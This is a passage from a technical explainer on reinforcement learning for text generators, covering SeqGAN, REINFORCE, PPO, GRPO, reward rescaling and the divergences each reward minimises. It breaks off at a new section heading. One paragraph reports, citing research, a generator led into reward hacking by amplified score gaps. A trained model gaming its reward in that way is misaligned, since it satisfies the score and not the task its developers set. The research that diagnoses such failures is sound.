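The averages agree for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the token drawn. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the short proof. The average contribution of $b$ to the update is

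$$\sum_y G_\theta(y)\, b\, \nabla \log G_\theta(y) = b \sum_y \nabla G_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero. This holds for each prefix separately, so the baseline can differ between prefixes.

*SeqGAN* multiplies the gradient by $Q$ without subtracting a baseline. Its rewards are probabilities, which are never negative, so each update pushes up whichever token the generator drew. The problem gets worse as the adversarial game approaches its goal, where the evaluator gives every text about 0.5. Suppose "sat" and "the" are equally likely, and "sat" has a reward of 0.52 and "the" 0.48. Without a baseline, a single draw changes $z$ for "sat" by either +0.26 or −0.24, and the average change is only +0.01. Nearly all of each update is noise, which takes a great many samples to cancel. Subtracting a baseline of 0.50 from the rewards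 makes the change +0.01 on every draw.

Wang and colleagues call the state value $V$ the optimal baseline, which is true in this example only because the two tokens are equally likely. If the generator chose "sat" nine times out of ten, with the original values of 0.60 and 0.20, a baseline of 0.24 would remove all the noise, while the state value, 0.56, would give noisier updates than no baseline. The state value is still a sensible default because subtracting it removes any constant that all the scores share.

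### Why one score per text is enough

A program can calculate a correct policy gradient without any rollouts. After the generator writes a token, it continues the text at random according to its own probabilities, which is exactly what a rollout does. The score of the finished text is therefore an unbiased estimate of $Q$ for every token in it, meaning that the estimate is right on average. Replacing each $Q$ in the formula with that one score gives

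$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_\theta}\big[D(Y)\, \nabla \log G_\theta(Y)\big]$$

This is Williams's REINFORCE rule, with the whole text as a single action. In the earlier example, four completions of "the cat sat" scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Any one of these scores is a valid estimate of the value of "sat", and averaging the four only reduces the noise. If a model other than the current generator writes the completions, the update can be wrong on average.

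Using 16 rollouts per position for a 20-token sentence takes 3,040 extra tokens. That is enough to generate 152 new sentences of the same length, each with an unbiased estimate for all its own tokens. Rollouts are therefore worthwhile only if they reduce noise more than the new sentences would.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models should be trained by treating the whole text as one action when the only reward comes at the end. In its experiments with a reward learned from human preferences, methods that did this worked at least as well as those that model partial texts. The paper attributes this to starting from a pretrained language model, which gives almost all its probability to a few tokens at each step, so the updates are less noisy than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Earlier reports that REINFORCE fails on text came from generators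 with random or weak starting parameters, which fits the small recurrent networks of 2016 better than today's models.

### SeqGAN's training loop

The derivation covers one update against one evaluator. SeqGAN's full procedure alternates between updating the generator and updating the evaluator:

1. Train the generator on the reference texts by maximum likelihood.
2. Have the generator write texts, and train the evaluator to distinguish them from the reference texts.
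3. Generator steps: write a text, estimate $Q$ for each of its tokens with rollouts, and update the generator with the policy gradient. Repeat this a set number of times.
4. Evaluator steps: have the current generator write as many texts as there are reference texts, and train the evaluator on both sets for $k$ passes. Repeat this a set number of times, with newly written texts each time.
5. Return to step 3 until the generator stops improving.

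*SeqGAN* used artificial data to test how the balance between steps 3 and 4 affects training. The reference texts were 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens, produced by a recurrent network with random parameters. This network can calculate the probability of any sequence, so the experimenters could measure how likely it was to produce the generator's output.

| Training schedule | Result |
|---|---|
| Many generator steps for each round of evaluator training | Fast improvement at first, then instability |
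| More passes over the data in each round of evaluator training | Less instability |
| Evaluator training after every short round of generator training | Stable learning |
| Several new sets of generated texts in each round of evaluator training | Better overall results, and stable |

When the generator takes many training steps without an update to the evaluator, its texts move away from those the evaluator learned to recognise, and the scores become misleading. Training the evaluator on newly generated texts helps because their supply is unlimited, whereas the reference set is fixed. *SeqGAN* explains that the evaluator has to be updated as the generator changes because the theory of adversarial networks assumes the best possible evaluator for the current generator.

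A good evaluator helps little if the generator is too weak. In another test, the generator had only 20 passes of likelihood training, when it needed about 150 to level off. Adversarial training then improved it slowly and unstably, because the evaluator recognised almost all of its output as fake.

These experiments support frequent evaluator updates and thorough pretraining, but the best ratio of steps may differ for real text. The measure also doesn't account for variety, so a generator could score well by repeating a few very probable sequences.

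### Reusing texts with PPO

In the basic method, each batch of texts can be used for only one update, because the policy gradient is an average over texts from the current generator and each update changes the generator slightly. Generating text with a large model takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to reuse a batch for several updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for this, known as PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They developed it for simulated robots and video games, and it later became the standard way to train language models on human preferences.

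PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the generator wrote the text:

$$\rho_t = \frac{G_\theta(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})}{G_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})}$$

For each token, training then raises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Before the first update, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient weighted by the advantage.

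Suppose "sat" has an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.20. Once its probability passes 0.6, the ratio exceeds 1.2 and the token stops contributing to the gradient. If updates for other tokens push the probability of "sat" down to 0.35, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. PPO therefore limits how far a batch can move a token's probability in the direction its advantage favours, while still correcting moves in the opposite direction.

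Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The second average was negative because, on one task, the policy trained without limits did far worse than a random one.

PPO also trains a second network to predict $V$ for every prefix. Suppose this network predicts 0.40 for "the cat" and 0.60 for "the cat sat", and the finished text scores 0.2. The advantage of "sat" could be the difference between the two predictions, +0.20, or the final score minus the prediction for "the cat", −0.20. Using the final score is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, because the network then supplies only a baseline. Using the two predictions is less noisy but lets the network's errors bias the update. The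 PPO setting $\lambda$ blends the two, from predictions only at 0 to the final score at 1.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that language models may not need much of this. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences, the reward was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, so removing it made no meaningful difference. Plain REINFORCE methods had win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. The contrast with the robot tasks makes sense if a pretrained generator changes only slightly between batches. However, Ahmadian and colleagues kept their reward model fixed, so they did not test how much protection a generator needs when the evaluator changes too.

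### Comparing texts with GRPO

For a language model, the value network is usually about as large as the generator, and it must learn to predict the reward at every token from a score that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes this network. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of $K$ texts, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

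$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of text $i$, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in text $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each text and then over the texts in the group. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's probabilities move away from those of a fixed starting model.

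*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 texts per question, scored them with a learned reward model, and made only one update per batch. Every ratio is therefore still 1 when the program calculates the gradient, so the clipping has no effect. Apart from the KL penalty and the rescaling, the method is REINFORCE with a group average as its baseline. The training raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

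Suppose the prompt is "the cat" and the group has four texts. Two continue with "sat" and score 0.9 and 0.2, and two continue with "the" and score 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4, so before division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.5, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. Each word gets its text's advantage, so "sat" gets +0.5 in one text and −0.2 in the other, depending on what came after it. A misspelled word in the best text would also get +0.5.

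Giving every token the same credit makes the update noisier but not wrong on average, because a text's final score is an unbiased estimate of $Q$ for each of its tokens. A good token gets too little credit in a poor text and too much in a strong one, and these errors cancel out over many groups. Dividing by the standard deviation and averaging over each text's tokens do change the average update, because they change how much weight different prompts and texts get.

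The group mean includes the text's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on what the generator drew. This is harmless here because it only makes the updates smaller. Subtracting the mean of all $K$ rewards gives exactly $(K-1)/K$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other $K-1$. In the example, the text that scored 0.9 is 0.67 above the mean of the other three, and three quarters of that is 0.5. With 64 texts, the updates shrink by less than 2%. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), avoids the issue by leaving out the text's own reward.

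If all the texts in a group get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the rewards produce no update. This happens often when a verifier marks answers only as right or wrong. It is rarer with a learned evaluator, which can give slightly different scores to texts of similar quality.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, methods without a value network, such as GRPO, had become the default for language models by 2026. Language models can easily write many texts for the same prompt, and omitting the value network saves a lot of memory. The survey also notes that recent versions of PPO clearly help on long chains of reasoning, where comparing whole texts is less reliable.

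Developers have also changed GRPO itself. Wang and colleagues describe how the developers of two language models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, dropped the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit so that it is further from 1 than the lower limit. The usual upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token that starts at 0.01 gets no further push upward in that update once it reaches 0.012. As a result, promising but unlikely tokens become more probable very slowly.

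Some versions give different credit to different tokens. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a reward model that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the rescaled scores for the step it belongs to and all later steps. TEMPO, a method described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, treats the texts in a group as a tree that branches where they begin to differ, and adjusts the credit at each branch.

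GRPO can also update the evaluator, as SeqGAN does. In an iterative version, *DeepSeekMath* retrained the reward model on the generator's latest texts, mixed with 10% older data. It then used the current generator as the reference for the KL penalty in the next round.

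## Why are the scores rescaled, and what does rescaling change?

In a policy gradient, a text's score sets the size of the update. If the evaluator classifies every generated text as fake with high confidence, all the scores are close to zero and the generator barely changes. Researchers call this saturation, or the vanishing gradient problem.

Suppose the evaluator gives a batch of four generated texts scores of 0.012, 0.010, 0.008 and 0.002. Subtracting the mean of 0.008 leaves advantages of +0.004, +0.002, 0 and −0.006. If the scores were 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each advantage would be 50 times as large. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 50 would compensate for the small advantages in this batch, but the rate would be far too high once the generator improved and its scores rose.

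A more accurate evaluator can be a worse source of reward. In *Neural Text Generation*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compare two evaluators that rank five sentences in the same order, from "I have a pen which writes well" down to "pen a pen pen I am". One gives them scores from 0.9 to 0.3. The other gives the two best sentences almost exactly 1 and the three worst $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$. The two evaluators are equally accurate by any measure that depends only on order, but Lu and colleagues report that generators learn much faster and more stably from the first. The second evaluator's scores are saturated, meaning they are bunched near 0 and 1, but they still preserve the order of the bad sentences and the ratios between their scores. Remedies for saturation use one or the other.

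### One batch, several remedies

The table shows how much weight each of the four texts gets under different methods.

| Weight | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's score $D$ | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Score minus batch mean | +0.004 | +0.002 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Log-odds minus batch mean | +0.60 | +0.41 | +0.19 | −1.20 |
| MaliGAN, before its baseline | 0.376 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.062 |
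| LeakGAN | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| GRPO | +1.07 | +0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |

The log-odds of a score $D$, $\log(D/(1-D))$, turn ratios between small scores into differences. Text 4's score is a quarter of text 3's, so its log-odds are lower by about $\log 4 = 1.39$. The gap would be almost the same if both scores were a thousand times smaller.

MaliGAN, by Che and colleagues, uses the odds $D/(1-D)$ without the logarithm and divides each text's odds by the sum over the batch to get its weight. Text 1 has odds of 0.012 / 0.988 = 0.0121, and the four odds add up to 0.0323, so its weight is 0.376. The weights add up to 1 however low the scores are. MaliGAN then subtracts a baseline, which *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, describes as a moving average of the reward. With a baseline of 0.25, the average weight, the four texts would get advantages of +0.126, +0.063,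 0 and −0.188, about 30 times the unscaled ones.

Odds work less well as weights when scores are high. A text that scores 0.99 has odds of 99, while one that scores 0.5 has odds of 1. In a batch with one text at 0.99 and three at 0.5, the first gets 97% of the weight, so the update depends almost entirely on that text.

RankGAN, which *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (2017) introduced, replaces the evaluator's real-or-fake judgement with a comparison. Its ranker converts each text into a list of features and measures how similar they are to the features of a reference text $u$. The similarity $\alpha(Y, u)$ is a cosine, so it lies between −1 and 1. The ranker then compares the text with the others in a comparison set $C$:

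$$S(Y \mid u, C) = \frac{e^{\gamma\,\alpha(Y, u)}}{\sum_{Y' \in C} e^{\gamma\,\alpha(Y', u)}}$$

Averaging this over several reference texts $u$ gives the ranking score, which is the generator's reward. Training the ranker raises the scores of real texts ranked among generated ones and lowers the scores of generated texts ranked among real ones. For an unfinished text, the reward is the average ranking score of its rollouts.

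Suppose the comparison set holds one generated text and three real ones. The generated text has a similarity of 0.6 to the reference text, and each real text has 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the generated text scores 0.21, not far below the 0.25 it would get if all four were equally similar. Because the cosine is bounded, even the worst possible text would score 0.043, so the reward cannot vanish. A larger $\gamma$ separates the texts more sharply but brings back the risk of saturation. With $\gamma = 10$, the same generated text scores only 0.043.

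RankGAN needs extra reference texts for each comparison, so it takes more computation than SeqGAN. *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* reports that the sizes of the reference and comparison sets had little effect on the results.

LeakGAN applies the idea of ranking to the scores of an ordinary evaluator. Guo and colleagues call their method bootstrapped rescaled activation. For a batch of $B$ texts, it replaces each score with

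$$R_i = \sigma\!\left(\delta\left(0.5 - \frac{\text{rank}(i)}{B}\right)\right)$$

where the best text has rank 1, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function and $\delta$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\delta = 12$, the best of four texts gets $\sigma(12 \times 0.25) = \sigma(3) = 0.953$. The program does this separately for each token position, ranking the batch's values for the first token, then those for the second, and so on. Every position in every batch therefore gets the same set of rewards in a different order. Guo and colleagues list two benefits: the rewards stay on a stable scale, and the gradient does not vanish.

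The table also shows how much ranking can distort the scores. Texts 1 and 2 differ by only 0.002 in score, but their weights differ by 0.453. Texts 3 and 4 differ by three times as much in score, but their weights differ by only 0.045.

GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the batch's standard deviation, here 0.0037. This keeps the differences in proportion, so text 1 still gets twice the advantage of text 2, but the typical size of an advantage is now about 1, whatever the scores were.

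### What ranking and standardising discard

If we add 0.5 to every score in the example, the batch becomes 0.512, 0.510, 0.508 and 0.502. A generator that nearly matches the reference texts would get scores like these, and the remaining differences could easily be random errors by the evaluator, so the update should be small. Subtracting the mean gives the same tiny advantages as before. MaliGAN's weights are all within 0.006 of 0.25, so its update nearly disappears once it subtracts a baseline. LeakGAN and GRPO give the texts exactly the same weights as in the saturated batch, so the generator keeps making full-sized updates when it has little left to learn.

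Any method with a baseline removes the overall level of the scores, which is harmless. Standardising also divides by the standard deviation, which removes information about how far apart the scores are. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the gap in quality is much larger in the first group. The paper instead subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed factor of 6.

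In a group of two texts, standardising preserves which text scored higher but not by how much, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. If the rewards differ by $d$, each is $d/2$ from the mean and the standard deviation is also $d/2$, so the better text gets +1 and the worse one −1. The paper also studied rewards that include a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. With those rewards, standardising changed the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19, measured as a share of all answers. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

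Ranking discards more information than standardising because it keeps the order of the scores but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. *HumorGen* (2026), which trained a model to write jokes, at first kept standardised scores because the gaps between the jokes' ratings showed how strongly judges preferred one joke to another. It also tested ranks spaced evenly from −1 to 1. A few outstanding jokes had skewed the standardised scores, and ranking removed that skew, so exactly half the jokes counted as above average.

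Enlarging small differences can do harm when the learned reward is noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the text's true quality plus random noise. The variance of a group's rewards is then roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise. When the texts are about equally good, most of the standard deviation comes from noise, and dividing by it makes the noise as large as a real difference in quality in another group.

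The same paper tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model learned from comparisons between texts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges answers, removing the division raised the win rate from 57.0% to 61.2%. In creative writing, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, and the answers became slightly more varied. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found the same problem in image generation. When a reward model gave nearly identical scores to all the images in a group, standardising magnified the gaps, an effect the paper calls "illusory advantage", and this led the generator into reward hacking.

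### Averaging before or after the transform

With rollouts, the program must also either transform each score before averaging or transform the average. The results differ for any curved function. In the earlier example, four completions of "the cat sat" scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.60. Converting that mean to odds gives 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Converting each score first gives odds of 9, 1.5, 2.33 and 0.25, with a mean of 3.27, most of it from the completion that scored 0.9.

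If the reward for a finished text is its odds, the action value is the expected odds, so it is correct to convert each rollout's score to odds and then average. Averaging the scores before converting them makes the result depend on the number of rollouts as well. The two methods agree for a single rollout but converge to different values as the number of rollouts grows. LeakGAN ranks averaged scores, so its weight for an early token does not estimate the expected weight of the finished text.

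The order of averaging and rescaling matters less for the log-odds in this example. The average of the log-odds over the four completions is 0.52, and the log-odds of the mean score are 0.41. The order can matter a great deal when one completion scores close to zero, because its log-odds are large and negative while its effect on the mean score is small.

### The dispute over the standard deviation

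The best-known criticism of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, made by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, is that it gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Nearly all the answers to these questions are right or nearly all are wrong, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by a small number increases their weight. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

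Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the length of each text. That division spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty, and the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. On competition maths problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, it is hard to tell from these results what effect dividing by the standard deviation has on its own.

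Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the division changes when rewards are either 0 or 1. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, subtracting only the mean raises the average of $p$ over all questions. Dividing by the standard deviation instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of this function is

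$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

An improvement of one percentage point therefore counts for 4.6 on a question the model solves 5% or 95% of the time, and for 2 on a question it solves half the time. Without the division, it counts for 1 on every question. Questions the model solves half the time produce the largest updates with or without the division, because they offer the clearest contrast between right and wrong answers, but the division makes the difference between their updates and those of other questions smaller.

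Bay and Yearick estimated the effect from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on about 216,000 maths problems. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the total update that comes from extreme questions, those solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups for extreme questions contain all right or all wrong answers and so produce no update. The extra weight can help. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But the simulation gave each question one parameter of its own, so learning one question could not help or harm performance on another, as it can in a language model.

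Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as a way of choosing a suitable step size for each question. They prove, for a simplified model, that the expected reward curves less sharply when the variance of the rewards is low. A larger step is then safe, and dividing by a small standard deviation provides one. Their proof of faster learning assumes that updates for different questions do not interfere. They found this was nearly true at the start of training and became less true later.

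In a direct comparison using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, dividing the scores made no difference for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the method with division led by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on harder problems. When the larger model could already solve most of its training problems, the methods' final results were too close to tell apart.

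Other tests have found even smaller effects. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on GSM8K reached an accuracy of 0.526 with standard GRPO. Two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544, so the average gain was smaller than the difference between the two runs.

Standardising can also favour overconfidence when the outcome is random, as in forecasting. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a model samples two forecasts, 0.90 and 0.95. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The honest forecast, 0.90, averages −0.325 and the overconfident one averages −0.346, because the overconfident forecast gets a much lower reward when the event does not happen. But in a group of two, standardising gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of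 the gap. The overconfident forecast gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, so its average advantage is +0.8.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) showed that GRPO produces overconfident forecasts and that removing the division leaves the updates approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trained forecasting models without the division, proved that the distortion disappears only if the rewards are equally spread out for every possible outcome. Otherwise, the division can make forecasts too confident or too cautious, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

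The argument for dividing by each prompt's standard deviation relies on rewards that are exactly right or wrong. With such rewards, a low standard deviation shows that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With a learned evaluator, it may only mean that the texts are about equally good and the remaining differences in score are error. The results with noisy reward models are therefore more relevant to a learned evaluator, and they favour dropping the division. However, dropping it does not solve saturation. A fixed multiplier does not adapt to falling scores, so the log-odds are a more natural replacement. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that all prompts share one scale. In tests by Ge and colleagues on harder problems, this did better than no division but worse than dividing within each prompt.

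### The density ratio behind the score

So far, rescaling has looked like a numerical repair. It also changes what the generator learns, because each function of the score rewards a different way of resembling the reference texts. To see this, we need the ideal evaluator. Let $\tau(Y)$ be the probability of text $Y$ among the reference texts and $\pi(Y)$ its probability under the generator, written $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $G_\theta$ in earlier sections. The evaluator's loss from text $Y$ is

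$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tau(Y)\log D(Y) + \pi(Y)\log(1 - D(Y))\big]$$

If the evaluator can choose its score for each text freely, the loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to $D(Y)$ is zero. This gives the earlier formula for the best possible evaluator, and with it the odds:

$$\frac{\tau}{D} = \frac{\pi}{1-D} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\pi}, \qquad \frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{\tau}{\pi}$$

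For an ideal evaluator, the odds that a text is a reference equal the density ratio $\tau/\pi$, where $\tau$ is the text's probability among the references and $\pi$ is its probability under the generator. The log-odds are $\log\tau - \log\pi$.

This explains why MaliGAN uses the odds. As mentioned earlier, a reward of $\tau/\pi$ gives the likelihood update on average. It corrects for having sampled the texts from the wrong distribution, a technique known as importance sampling:

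$$\sum_Y \pi(Y)\,\frac{\tau(Y)}{\pi(Y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(Y) = \sum_Y \tau(Y)\,\nabla\log\pi(Y)$$

Goodfellow derives the same reward in his tutorial. Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues (2017) arrived at it independently of Che and colleagues in *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks*. They estimate the reference distribution by multiplying the generator's probability by the odds. This estimate is biased if the evaluator is not ideal. They also show that several other ways of training the evaluator lead to the same weights.

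The density ratio also gives the average that the odds should have, and MaliGAN's rescaling hides any departure from it. If the generator can write every reference text, the ideal odds average exactly 1 over its output, because $\sum_Y \pi(Y)\,\tau(Y)/\pi(Y) = 1$. In the saturated batch, the evaluator's odds average 0.008. Either the evaluator is overconfident, or over 99% of the weight belongs to good texts that the generator almost never writes and that are missing from the batch. Dividing by the batch's sum makes the weights add up to 1 in either case, so the generator learns from the least bad of the four texts even though all four are bad.

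### What each reward makes the generator learn

A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are the same. The most common one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \tau) = \sum_Y \pi(Y)\log\frac{\pi(Y)}{\tau(Y)}$$

The derivative of this sum with respect to $\pi(Y)$ is $\log(\pi/\tau) + 1$, which is 1 minus the ideal evaluator's log-odds. The constant 1 has no effect because the probabilities always add up to 1. A policy gradient with the log-odds as the reward therefore moves the generator in the direction that lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \tau)$. This calculation holds the evaluator fixed during the update, as the training program does.

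The same method works for other rewards. Let $m = (\tau+\pi)/2$ be the midpoint of the two distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert m)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert m)$. Twice this divergence has derivative $\log(1-D) + \log 2$ with respect to $\pi$, so training with the reward $-\log(1-D)$ lowers it. The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert m)$ is $-D$, so training with the plain score $D$ lowers that term.

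Suppose there are only two possible texts, A and B. The references contain them with probabilities $\tau = (0.8, 0.2)$, and the generator writes them with probabilities $\pi = (0.5, 0.5)$. The ideal evaluator gives A a score of 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.615 and B a score of 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286. The last two columns show each divergence before and after a small update that changes $\pi$ to $(0.51, 0.49)$.

| Reward | Text A | Text B | Divergence it lowers | Before | After |
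|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D/(1-D)$ | 1.600 | 0.400 | $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert \pi)$ | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| Log-odds | +0.470 | −0.916 | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \tau)$ | 0.223 | 0.209 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.956 | 0.336 | Twice Jensen-Shannon | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| $D$ | 0.615 | 0.286 | $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert m)$ | 0.054 | 0.051 |

All four rewards favour A, and a generator that can match the references exactly has the same target under each of them. A weaker generator will make some mistakes, and the rewards differ in how heavily they penalise each kind. The log-odds penalise nonsense far more than $-\log(1-D)$ or $D$ does. If the generator writes a nonsense text 10,000 times too often, the text's log-odds are −9.2, against 0 for a text with the right frequency. The gap between the same two texts is only 0.69 for $-\log(1-D)$ and 0.5 for $D$.

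If the generator writes a good text 10,000 times too rarely, that text's odds are 10,000, compared with 1 for a text with the right frequency, while $D$ rises only from 0.5 to almost 1. Using the odds as the reward heavily penalizes such omissions, as likelihood training does, but the generator has to write one of these texts before it can receive the reward. Most batches contain none, and an occasional batch contains one that dominates the update.

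Developers of image generators often use $\log D$ as the generator's reward to avoid saturation. For low scores it is almost the same as the log-odds. But *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that training with this reward lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \tau)$ minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) calls this combination contradictory because the KL term draws the distributions together while the Jensen-Shannon term, which has the wrong sign, pushes them apart. The 2017 paper also proves that the updates become very unstable when the evaluator is a noisy approximation of the ideal one.

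These results describe only the direction of a small update. If the evaluator in the example never changed, all four rewards would keep pushing the generator toward A until it wrote nothing else. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \tau)$ would then return to its starting value of 0.223, which is another reason to keep retraining the evaluator.

One also cannot tell from a divergence which reward trains best in practice. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) studied programs that learn to control simulated robots and play simple games by imitating an expert. They had a language model combine and modify known reward functions over many rounds, keeping those that brought the program's behaviour closest to the expert's. The resulting function outperformed the standard ones on tasks outside the search, although it did not come from any known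 divergence. They did not test it on text.

### Two gradients for the same reward

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) obtains a different divergence for the plain score $D$. Its method, VARL, trains language models with a verifier and human demonstrations together. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns $g(D)$, a function of the evaluator's score. The expected reward is the share of right answers multiplied by the average of $g(D)$. The analysis then substitutes the ideal evaluator into that average. For $g(D) = D$, this gives

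$$\sum_Y \pi\,\frac{\tau}{\tau+\pi} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_Y \frac{(\tau-\pi)^2}{\tau+\pi}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, so raising the average score lowers this divergence. In the two-text example, the divergence is 0.198 and the average score is 0.5 − 0.198 / 4 = 0.451.

The two results differ because the evaluator's score is now a function of the generator's probabilities. If $\pi(Y)$ rises, text $Y$ contributes more often to the average, which adds $D$. But the text also becomes less distinctive of the references, so its score falls, which subtracts $D(1-D)$. The full derivative is

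$$D - D(1-D) = D^2$$

To follow this gradient, a training program would have to weight every token of a text by $D^2$, which is 0.379 for A and 0.082 for B. A program that treats the reward as a constant uses $D$ instead, which is 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B, and so follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert m)$. The Vincze–Le Cam divergence therefore describes how high the average score would be once the evaluator had adapted to the generator, but not the direction of the update. Both divergences are zero only when the generator matches the references, so the distinction matters mainly when it cannot match them exactly.

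For some rewards, the two gradients point in opposite directions. Chirra and colleagues list minus the odds times the log-odds as a reward for lowering $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert \pi)$, derived by substituting the ideal evaluator. In the two-text example, this reward is −0.75 for A and +0.37 for B, so an update with the evaluator held fixed would make A rarer, although the generator already writes it too rarely. MaliGAN's reward, the odds alone, lowers the same divergence and correctly gives A the higher reward.

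*Right in the Right Way* prefers bounded rewards because they give direct control over the balance between the verifier and the evaluator. With $g(D) = D$, a right answer gets between 0 and 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so a right answer is never worth less than a wrong one. With the log-odds, a right answer that scored 0.01 would get −4.6, and the model would do better to give a wrong answer. The paper also notes that the plain score is the simplest bounded choice that penalises every difference from the demonstrations. But a bounded reward can saturate, so right answers that score 0.012 and 0.002 get almost the same reward, however different they are.

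## How noisy are the estimates, and what makes them steadier?

If a program repeats an update from the same starting point, it draws different texts, completes them differently and changes the generator's parameters by a different amount. Rescaling does not remove this noise, because it enlarges chance differences along with real ones. More sampling reduces the noise but does not correct the evaluator's mistakes, which recur every time.

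### Three sources of error

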